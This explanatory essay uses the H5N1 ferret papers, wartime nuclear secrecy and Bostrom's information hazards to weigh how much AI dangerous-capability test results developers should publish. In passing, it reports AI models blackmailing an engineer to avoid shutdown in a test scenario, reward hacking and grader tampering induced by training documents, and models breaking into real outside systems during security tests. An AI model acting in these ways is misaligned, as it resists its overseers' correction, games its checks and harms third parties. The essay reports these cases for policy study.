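# The H5N1 gain-of-function controversy and other dual-use analogies in AI disclosure debates

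## What is disputed, and how true information can cause harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. AI developers test their own models, and outside testers and government institutes also run evaluations. People in the field disagree about how much of the results to publish. Some fear that a detailed report will help people who want to cause such harm. Others answer that without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether its safety claims are sound.

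Both sides of the AI disclosure debate draw on older cases. In 2011 and 2012, scientists and governments argued over two papers on experiments that made a bird flu virus spread more easily. Governments kept nuclear research secret during the Second World War and the Cold War, and software researchers have developed rules for telling a company about a flaw before telling the public. The information did something different in each case. It supplied a method, showed that something was possible, or warned people who could fix a weakness, while a single AI evaluation report can do all three.

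### What an evaluation produces

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities that testers should look for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment and copy itself elsewhere. It distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It describes three groups of testers: the developer's own staff, who have the deepest access to the model; outside researchers who are given access by the developer; and independent auditors who judge whether a release is safe. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

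In a harmless invented example, a developer wants to know whether its model can help a beginner win plush toys from fairground claw machines. The testers write 100 questions about grip, swing and timing, with an answer key. The model does poorly when they simply ask the questions, but much better when they give it video stills and tell it to work out the claw's movement step by step. They then train a copy of the model further on claw machine manuals. Beginners who follow that copy's advice win one go in three, compared with one in twenty without it.

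The developer could now publish four things: the headline result, the test questions with their answers, the elicitation method, and the specially trained copy. Elicitation is the prompting, tool use or further training that testers use to try to bring out the most a model can do. It can greatly change a result. Shevlane and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance. A low score may therefore reflect weak testing, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

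### Bostrom's typology

Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He also distinguishes six ways such information travels.

A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea whose details a suitably prepared developer can fill in; Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or fact, even one already in the open literature, and so spares an adversary from searching through countless ways of doing harm. A *template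 hazard* comes from an example that others copy, perhaps without noticing, as people copy a bad role model. A *signaling hazard* comes from what a communication reveals about its sender, which is why serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks. An *evocation hazard* comes from how something is described, since a vivid description can trigger mental processes that dry prose would not.

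The first three fit the parts of an evaluation report most closely.

| Part of the report | What a claw-machine cheat would gain | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The knowledge that a beginner with a chatbot can beat the machines | Idea, or attention if the trick was already public |
| Questions and answer key | Worked facts about grip, swing and timing | Data |
| Elicitation method | A way to get similar help from another model | Data if the report prints the prompts, idea if it only outlines them |
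| Specially trained copy | The help itself | Data, in the form of a working tool |

Signaling and evocation play a minor part. Rivals can learn from a high score how capable the developer's model is, and a film of a teenager carrying off forty plush bears will spread more widely than a column of percentages.

Withholding information also carries risks. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, if a report redacts question 37 and prints the other 99, a cheat can see which question to look for.

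Bostrom meant his typology as a catalogue of harms, not an argument for secrecy. He did not assess how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he wrote that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to do so first. In many cases he thought it best to proceed as though the hazard did not exist. Where the danger comes from partial information, releasing more may be the remedy. He also observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders access to secrets is the chief source of power. He ended the paper with two opposed responses, promoting knowledge more selectively and committing firmly to free inquiry, and did not choose between them.

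A list of possible harms cannot settle whether to publish, because almost any useful finding will appear on it. The claw-machine result helps a cheat who reads it, but it also helps the fairground owner, who can change the timing of the claw. Which effect is larger depends on how many cheats read the report, what they could have found out anyway, how quickly owners can act, and what else goes wrong when outsiders cannot check the developer's claim. The typology has no figures for these factors, but it does help identify what kind of harm an objector has in mind and which part of a report would cause it.

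### Four kinds of hazardous information

Shevlane and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI tests. They warned that measuring dangerous capabilities could spread them or speed up their development, and they named four kinds of material that might have this effect.

Results come first on their list because a published finding could demonstrate a new offensive technology and so draw investment into weapons programmes, cyberattacks or the digital oppression of citizens. The paper gives the atomic bomb as an example, repeating the remark that the most valuable secret about the bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Evaluation datasets are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm, because someone else could train a model on the questions and answers. Elicitation techniques could help a bad actor draw the same abilities out of a similar model. The paper advises particular caution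 with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.

The paper distinguishes between two ways of making a model more dangerous for a test. One is to follow an off-the-shelf recipe. The other is to do work that could count as a research contribution in its own right, which the paper describes as arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, where experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. Such work might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

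The bomb comparison applies to the decision to announce a result, while the gain-of-function comparison applies to the earlier decision to create something dangerous at all, which carries a risk even if nothing is published. The paper presents all four kinds as possibilities, but it does not estimate how likely any of them is or cite a case in which a published evaluation led to an attack.

The paper treated competitive pressure as a separate hazard. A developer that shares results before release may alert rivals to a coming product, and they may rush their own release and spend less time on safety. Since dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, reports of them may also show a rival that it is falling behind. The paper sketched a policy under which developers would promptly tell each other about unexpected alignment problems, report dangerous capabilities only once they pass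 a high threshold, and withhold the finer detail until release. This harm can occur without the involvement of a criminal or hostile state. It is also the only one of the five hazards for which secrecy serves a company's ordinary commercial interest, so Bostrom's caution about special interests applies to it with some force.

### The case for publishing

The same paper recommended that developers report incidents to other developers and regulators, open their risk assessments to comment before release, publish their results scientifically, and give demonstrations to policymakers and the public. Later work has explained why outsiders need this material and how much they need.

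One reason is that tests contain mistakes and unexplained choices. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complained that developers' reports look like scientific papers but often omit basic facts about method. Their example was OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which changed a known benchmark of laboratory questions from multiple choice to open-ended answers. The change can improve the test, but outsiders can follow it only if the developer documents it. Percentages also need context. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), points out that a model with 83 right answers out of 100 has a plausible range of roughly 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better. Similarly, readers can't judge the claw machine result of "one go in three" unless the developer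 says how many goes the beginners had.

Regulators need to know which version of a model was tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued for testing each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses harmful requests with them, a company might offer it through a monitored service but should not release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users could remove the refusals. That decision requires both results. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025, they found that developers rarely reported both. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence.

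Another argument for disclosure is that it holds AI companies accountable. The 2025 Transformer article *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The article argued that without binding rules, openness was the only workable check on the companies. McCaslin and colleagues noted that when outsiders could not examine the evidence, Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. The Transformer article also said that biosecurity experts and officials should be told immediately if a model could explain new routes to biological weapons. That is a strong argument for telling people who can prepare, but it does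 not by itself show that everyone else should be told at the same time.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applied a common reporting format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting, though it covered AI tests in general, not only tests of dangerous capabilities.

Most reporting standards fall between full disclosure and secrecy. ISED makes openness the default, with exceptions for datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could leak into training. It proposes one level of detail for the public, another for trusted bodies such as governments, and the fullest account of a model's weaknesses for its developer. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one sample question per test but let the developer redact the sensitive parts. If a developer withholds more, they want an independent body to review the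 missing material and state its findings in the report.

These arrangements deal well with data hazards. A fairground owner can learn how the testers wrote and marked the questions without seeing the answer key. The arrangements do much less about idea hazards, because no one can announce a headline result while redacting it. The public also has to trust the body that saw the withheld material.

### Published tests as training data

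Publishing an AI evaluation can change later models, a risk the older cases lack because a virus does not change when a journal describes it. Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, which can include the tests for earlier models.

The familiar form of the problem is contamination. If the claw-machine questions go online, a later model may learn the answers in training, and its score will no longer show how well it handles new questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a trial in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from a public site and none of ten recent ones. They recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so, much as the College Board does with the SAT. ISED suggests holding back a large share of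 the questions. Test developers can also plant "canary strings", distinctive markers that help reveal whether the text has entered a training set but do not keep it out.

Contamination can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic had published a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The scenario tested alignment, but capability tests can leak in the same way. For later experiments, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used models whose initial training predated publication, so that they could not have read about the scenario. Training on similar scenarios lowered the blackmail rate but did not reduce misconduct on other tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. As Silicon Canals (2026) noted,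 a footnote says that later models may have seen descriptions of the test in training.

A less familiar worry is that descriptions of bad behaviour may encourage it. Bostrom's term "template hazards" fits this worry, though he had people and firms in mind. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude as often gaming its instructions to earn a high score but contained no demonstrations. In the largest model, the rate of such gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Later safety training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as tampering with the code that graded the model, though some milder effects remained. The researchers called the work preliminary, and they used about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), vastly more than any evaluation report contains.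 There are also signs of the effect outside such experiments. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic researchers report evidence in some tests that data from earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text and gave them thousands of questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful action to choose from. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised this to 51%, but made no difference on questions about situations the documents didn't cover. After standard safety training, the model given these extra documents behaved better than the ordinary one, although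 the harm lasted when the researchers added such documents late in training. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the original 45% to 31%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Withholding descriptions of the threat therefore helped less than adding descriptions of good behavior, at least for small models answering two-option questions.

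## H5N1: publishing the details of a dangerous experiment

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997, when 18 people in China caught it and six died. It spreads easily among birds but rarely between people. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Virologists wanted to know whether the virus could start spreading easily from person to person.

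The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to investigate whether H5N1 could spread through the air among mammals, which nobody knew at the time. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both worked with ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The groups used different methods, but each produced a modified virus that travelled through the air between ferrets in separate cages.

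### The advice to redact

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. He said there that his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review both papers.

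On December 20, 2011, NIH announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard and tried to contain the data hazard. Its advice was not binding, and the government had no power over the journals. The editors agreed to consider the cuts if the government found a way to give the full details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them.

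Board members explained their unanimous recommendation in *Science* in January 2012, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. They believed the basic result would alert governments to the threat without giving an attacker instructions.

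That same month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible. They later extended it, and it lasted until January 2013.

### Why redaction failed

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including researchers involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". Some pointed out that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details because the methods were familiar. The group also saw no practical way to send them to laboratories worldwide and keep them confidential. Nobody had settled who would qualify for access or who would decide.

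Under a 2011 international agreement, countries share flu virus samples and receive a share of the benefits of the research in return. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might see restricted results as a breach of that bargain and become less willing to send samples.

Agreeing to redact the papers triggered export controls, which obstructed the private sharing that redaction depended on. Governments restrict the export of technology that could help someone make weapons, and the restrictions can cover information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share it freely. *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (GBH, 2012) explains that the two groups lost this exemption once they agreed to limit access. The Dutch government had to issue a special licence before a few health experts could see the details in Geneva,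 according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (CIDRAP, 2012). When the US board met again in March, its foreign experts could read the revised papers only under export licences, and they had to hand back their copies.

Freedom-of-information law may also have been an obstacle, since members of the public can request unclassified documents from US agencies, but there is little evidence for this. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, mentioned only "various legal and security impediments". The Congressional Research Service discussed export control at length but did not list information requests among the obstacles.

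Imperiale recalled officials telling the board that they could not share the details with only some people. The board's own *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (NSABB, 2012) says only that officials had not yet found a mechanism for doing so and were still looking. Either way, the board had to choose between full publication and none, options the draft called "binary".

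### The reversal

The board voted on the revised papers on March 29 and 30, 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The vote on Fouchier's was 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision.

The majority thought the mutations Fouchier reported did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so his paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The six dissenters thought the modified virus looked as dangerous as its parent and that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

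The lack of a private channel was only one of the things that had changed since December. One author had made clear that his virus, though it spread through the air, killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The board had also seen new data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. It did not say how much weight it gave each factor. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that redaction was wrong in principle. The board still wanted a channel for restricted sharing, because it expected other research to soon produce findings too dangerous to circulate widely.

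Both journals published the papers later that year, but Fouchier's government first required him to get an export licence. He initially defied the requirement, maintaining that his work was basic research and exempt from export control, but then applied for a licence and received it. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement in court, and in 2013 a district court sided with the government. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. This left open whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

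The editors of *Nature* decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. The editors of *Science* favoured building an international system for restricted access.

### Did the details help surveillance?

The strongest public health argument for publishing was that laboratories tracking wild flu could use the details. Gounder argues in *Fauci hearing fact-check* that sequencing H5N1 samples alone could not tell a laboratory which genetic changes mattered. The experiments provided a list of changes to watch for, which the WHO group expected would also help with vaccine development.

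The board's six dissenters doubted this because the virus might evolve differently in nature, and laboratories that concentrated on the published mutations might miss more important ones. They also thought surveillance at the time was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Kawaoka himself advised looking for the traits that genetic changes produce rather than for particular changes. His advice supports the research but makes a fixed list of mutations less valuable.

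The claimed benefit was a prediction, and even the board's majority wrote that confirming it would require more research. A list of warning signs is of little use where nobody collects samples or sequences them quickly. Governments could also have learned from the redacted papers that H5N1 posed a pandemic threat, so the details added a narrower benefit. But the board could not separate that benefit from the danger, because surveillance laboratories would look for the same mutations that an attacker would want to make.

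### From oversight to a funding ban

NIH funded both studies but did not recognise how dangerous their results might be until the papers were submitted for publication. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on certain pathogens for seven types of experiment. NIH checked 785 projects and classed ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

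In July 2026 a much stricter policy replaced them all. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work with a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that aims at any of seven outcomes, achieves one, or runs a substantial risk of doing so. The outcomes are:

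- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- creating or reviving an extinct or eradicated agent.

The ferret experiments were designed to make H5N1 more transmissible, so they would probably fall under the ban today. Agencies may still fund work that could lead to one of these outcomes if an independent review body finds that the work does not meet the definition. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop and report it within 24 hours.

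The ban covers only federal funding, though officials are considering rules for private research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's overly broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. The government gave agencies and institutions up to 180 days to implement the policy and kept an earlier suspension of such funding in force until then.

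Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, is still permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The policy counts an information hazard among the serious harms that can make an experiment dangerous, but its rules on publication are much looser. Journals "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly.

### Doing the work and publishing it

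People in the H5N1 dispute often treated whether to do such experiments and whether to publish them as one question. A modified virus can escape from a laboratory even if no journal describes it, but the risk that a stranger will copy the method depends heavily on what the researchers publish. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had complied with the laboratory rules and that the argument began only when he wanted to publish. The board's 2012 votes dealt with publication, while the 2026 ban deals mainly with the experiments. Someone could reasonably oppose making the viruses and still think that, once they existed, health laboratories needed the details.

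Shevlane and colleagues' gain-of-function comparison is about the experiment, not the reporting of a score, so it doesn't support an argument against publishing evaluation results. A critic who wants to use H5N1 to make that argument should point to the dispute over redaction instead.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues choose which AI capabilities to test by asking which would correspond to the kinds of experiment that biologists already regard as most worrying. They recommend testing for general capabilities instead of knowledge of named pathogens, since a list of names can miss a new threat. They say developers should run the tests before release and begin with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They note that biologists have also used these categories of experiment to judge what information to share, but their proposal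 concerns the choice of tests.

### How far an AI test resembles the ferret experiments

In most evaluations, testers give questions or tasks to a model that already exists, which is closer to sampling wild birds than to modifying a virus. Fouchier and Kawaoka's experiments created new viruses, whereas a model is equally capable whether or not its developer tests it, and a developer who doesn't test it knows less about it.

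Elicitation can make a test more like the ferret experiments if it involves further training. A better prompt leaves the model unchanged, but training produces a new version that somebody could steal, like the specially trained copy in the claw-machine example. If the training material were about pathogens instead of claw machines, the comparison with gain-of-function research would be fair. The testers could then also use the virologists' defence that someone else might do the work first and that defenders need warning. That defence is stronger when the testers have followed a well-known method than when they have invented a new one.

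The label can also draw attention away from ordinary AI development. Virologists made H5N1 more transmissible only to study it, but AI developers make their models more capable to sell them, and this everyday work usually adds far more capability than an evaluation does. A rule that covered only dangerous tests would miss most of the increase in capability.

An evaluation can cause harm even when testers add nothing to the model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their models.

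These cases are the closest AI parallel to a laboratory accident. The harm came from running the tests, so better containment might have prevented it, but secrecy about the results would not have. After the H5N1 dispute, Canada moved research on the virus's transmissibility to the highest level of laboratory containment, and AI testers could likewise set stricter requirements for their most dangerous tests. Unlike a virus, a model can act on what it finds, and testers would have to allow for this large difference. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

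### Redaction agreed in advance

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a way to decide what to publish from tests of AI models' biological capabilities. Its brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts the contents of an evaluation into three levels of access.

| Who may see it | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
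| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses, specialised training data and private test sets |

For many items, the level of disclosure can depend on the result. For example, a developer might normally name the model it tested, but should not if naming it would direct attackers to an unfixed weakness. It could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

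The biosecurity board had drafted something similar in November 2012. It listed four signs that a flu study might call for restricted publication: the work produced a strain that could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures were inadequate, and misuse would take little further information or skill. The board did not decide whether a study had to show all four. In AI, the last sign applies to a tested set of prompts that anyone could paste into a public model, but not to a headline score, which gives an attacker little help.

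The Frontier Model Forum scheme avoids some of the problems of 2012. Developers can agree on the levels before they know the results, whereas the flu researchers had finished their experiments and one had already spoken about his in Malta. The scheme also has fewer people to reach. The flu data could have been useful to health laboratories in many countries, while the details of an AI test matter most to a small number of developers, testers and government agencies. The Forum already gives its members a channel for sharing those details.

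The brief gives examples of trusted recipients but does not say how an outsider would qualify or who would settle a dispute. The WHO group had got stuck on much the same questions. The brief also does not deal with export control, though a US university that agreed to restrict the details of a biological test might lose the exemption for basic research, as the flu researchers did. Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so the brief puts the details in the middle level and suggests that the public might learn only the general approach or the hours spent.

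Some of those experts wanted developers to publish more when claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the brief allows a developer to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. That makes sense as a precaution, but readers may infer from a suddenly much shorter report that the testers found something. Outsiders also get the least evidence when they have the most reason to want it, and no independent reviewer is responsible for checking why the developer withheld the rest.

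## Nuclear secrecy: revealing that something can be done

The biosecurity board wanted to withhold the H5N1 methods but was willing to let everyone know that the experiments had worked. That compromise fails if the result itself is the most valuable secret, as Shevlane and colleagues suggested it was for the atomic bomb.

### What it was worth to know

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) makes the argument with technologies such as AI in mind. In 1939 nobody knew what a bomb would cost, or whether it would take years or decades to build. A French physicist published an estimate that a bomb would need at least 13 tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Nine months later two physicists in Britain put the figure at "a pound or two".

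Ord compares a government to a bidder in an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. A government that spent too little would lose its money and have no bomb. The feasibility of a bomb was a single "bit" of information, but a government that had it knew that a large enough bid would succeed, not just that it might.

The United States hesitated for three years and spent about $15 million before it fully committed to building an atomic bomb. In the three years after that, it spent more than a hundred times as much. In July 1941 a British committee finished a report concluding that a bomb was practical, and Britain sent a copy to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The report had no effect until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the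 American physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed the case with people who would act on it. The news that persuaded Washington was encouraging but badly wrong about the cost. The British had estimated that a uranium plant would cost less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually paid.

Ord's main evidence is the Soviet programme, which grew in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima. Neither case isolates the effect of knowing that a bomb was feasible. In early 1942 Soviet spies reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were working on a bomb, not that anyone had succeeded, and a year later the Soviet programme still had only about 20 scientists. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, but it also showed how destructive the weapon was and that a future rival had it. The end of the war in Europe had also freed Soviet resources. Stalin would have had good reasons to spend more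 even if his physicists had never doubted that a bomb was possible.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, while living in London. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. He saw that it might make a bomb possible, told few people, and gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

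In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. Szilard realised that Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris might now think of the chain reaction too. He meant to ask both men to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked it out independently within about a week.

Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but his plan needed everyone's agreement, and it failed when Joliot-Curie refused. The Paris team published two papers in *Nature*, on March 18 and April 22, and the second showed that fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later *The New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

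Ord notes that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle because he thought science should be open and stand above national disputes.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he got Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. He also got another physicist, Louis Turner, to delay a letter describing how to make what is now called plutonium, which offered a second route to a bomb without the enormous labour of separating uranium-235. Ord thinks Turner's letter would have moved other countries towards plutonium. That seems right for the Soviet Union, which learned of plutonium's value only in 1943, through spies. It is less convincing for Germany, where scientists worked out the theory for themselves in July 1940, two months after Szilard received the letter.

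### How the secrets got out

American secrecy gave away information too. Soviet scientists inferred that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists stopped appearing in journals. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have prevented this.

Another leak came from an edit to the Smyth Report, a public history of the Manhattan Project commissioned by its head, General Leslie Groves. Groves knew that his scientists would scatter after the war and that some would talk, so he wanted the report to draw a clear line between what they could and could not discuss. It came out on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. One sentence mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor. The government had meant to keep this problem secret, so it removed the sentence from the second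 release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

The Soviets had already learned most of the report's contents through spies. By one Soviet estimate, their agents delivered 10,000 typewritten pages, and historians often say that this saved the programme one or two years. Ord concludes that key ideas would leak from even a very secure AI laboratory within about two months to two years. He argues that developers therefore cannot count on a long lead in which to make a powerful system safe, and must do the safety work as they go. He acknowledges that Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, including the appeal of communism to many Western scientists.

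Governments overlooked important results that anyone could read. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in *Physical Review*, an American journal, in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed. The same year, an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other scientists protested the breach of secrecy. The Soviets used the paper three years later, after their spies had told them that plutonium mattered. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

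### The graphite story and AI laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, retells the graphite story in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series urging AI companies to protect their secrets from China. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms. The Germans considered graphite and heavy water, a rare form of water. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Aschenbrenner argues that the Germans had nothing to check Bothe's figure against because Fermi had not published. They chose heavy water, which he calls "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

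The first part of this is plausible. Ord also thinks that Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But he adds in a footnote that publication might not have helped them, since they seem to have missed the Soviet figures. Historians disagree about how long the error lasted. In Mark Walker's account, another German physicist traced Bothe's result in 1941 to impurities, but army officials still preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite looked too expensive.

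The claim that this choice doomed the German bomb is much weaker. German scientists mostly arranged their uranium in layers, which slowed them down, and did not try the better lattice arrangement until February 1945. The Nazis had driven many of the country's best physicists abroad. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, the German team used heavy water to produce more neutrons than it put in. Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, later recognised that they could have asked for a much larger programme at that point. They did not ask, and the project lost priority.

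Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to guard their model weights and what he calls "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind new models. He thinks they can, because only a few dozen people need to know the details of each breakthrough and trading firms already keep secrets that a rival could use after an hour's conversation. Ord looked at the same history and expected secrets to leak. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, the graphite case supports withholding methods and measurements. Fermi's figure was useful because it would have corrected a specific mistake. In an evaluation report, the closest equivalent would be an elicitation method that made a disappointing model succeed, rather than the final score.

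### Racing a rival who had fallen behind

Secrecy can also keep a race going after one side has dropped out. Britain and the United States started their programmes largely because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. From 1942 Germany was no longer making a serious attempt, but the Allies spied surprisingly little on its programme and learned how far behind it was only late in the war. By then they had nearly built the weapon, and their work had greatly helped the Soviet Union build one too. Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

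Ord defends the decision to race on the grounds that the scientists had to act on what they knew and that Germany had the industrial capacity to build a bomb. It spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. He concedes that signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly. The objection is also weaker as a case for publishing, because the Allies needed to know the state of German research, which American openness would not have revealed without German openness or better spying.

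An AI developer that hides poor results can likewise leave its rivals racing to catch up with a lead that does not exist. Publishing a low score would reassure them, provided they believed the testers had tried hard enough.

### Would a published score spur anyone?

Much of the uncertainty that made evidence of feasibility so valuable in 1940 is absent from AI. Companies already invest enormous sums in better models and advertise what those models can do. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it directly. Someone who cheats at fairground games and already uses a chatbot learns little from a report that chatbots can help with claw machines.

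A score could matter more if it concerned an unreleased model or an ability that outsiders had thought years away. It might also matter more to a government than to a company. Aschenbrenner took comfort that the Chinese leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it did not yet take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can. He expected a far larger espionage effort once it did. On that view, the most dangerous result to publish would be one that convinced Beijing. His own public essays argued at length that such AI might arrive by 2027.

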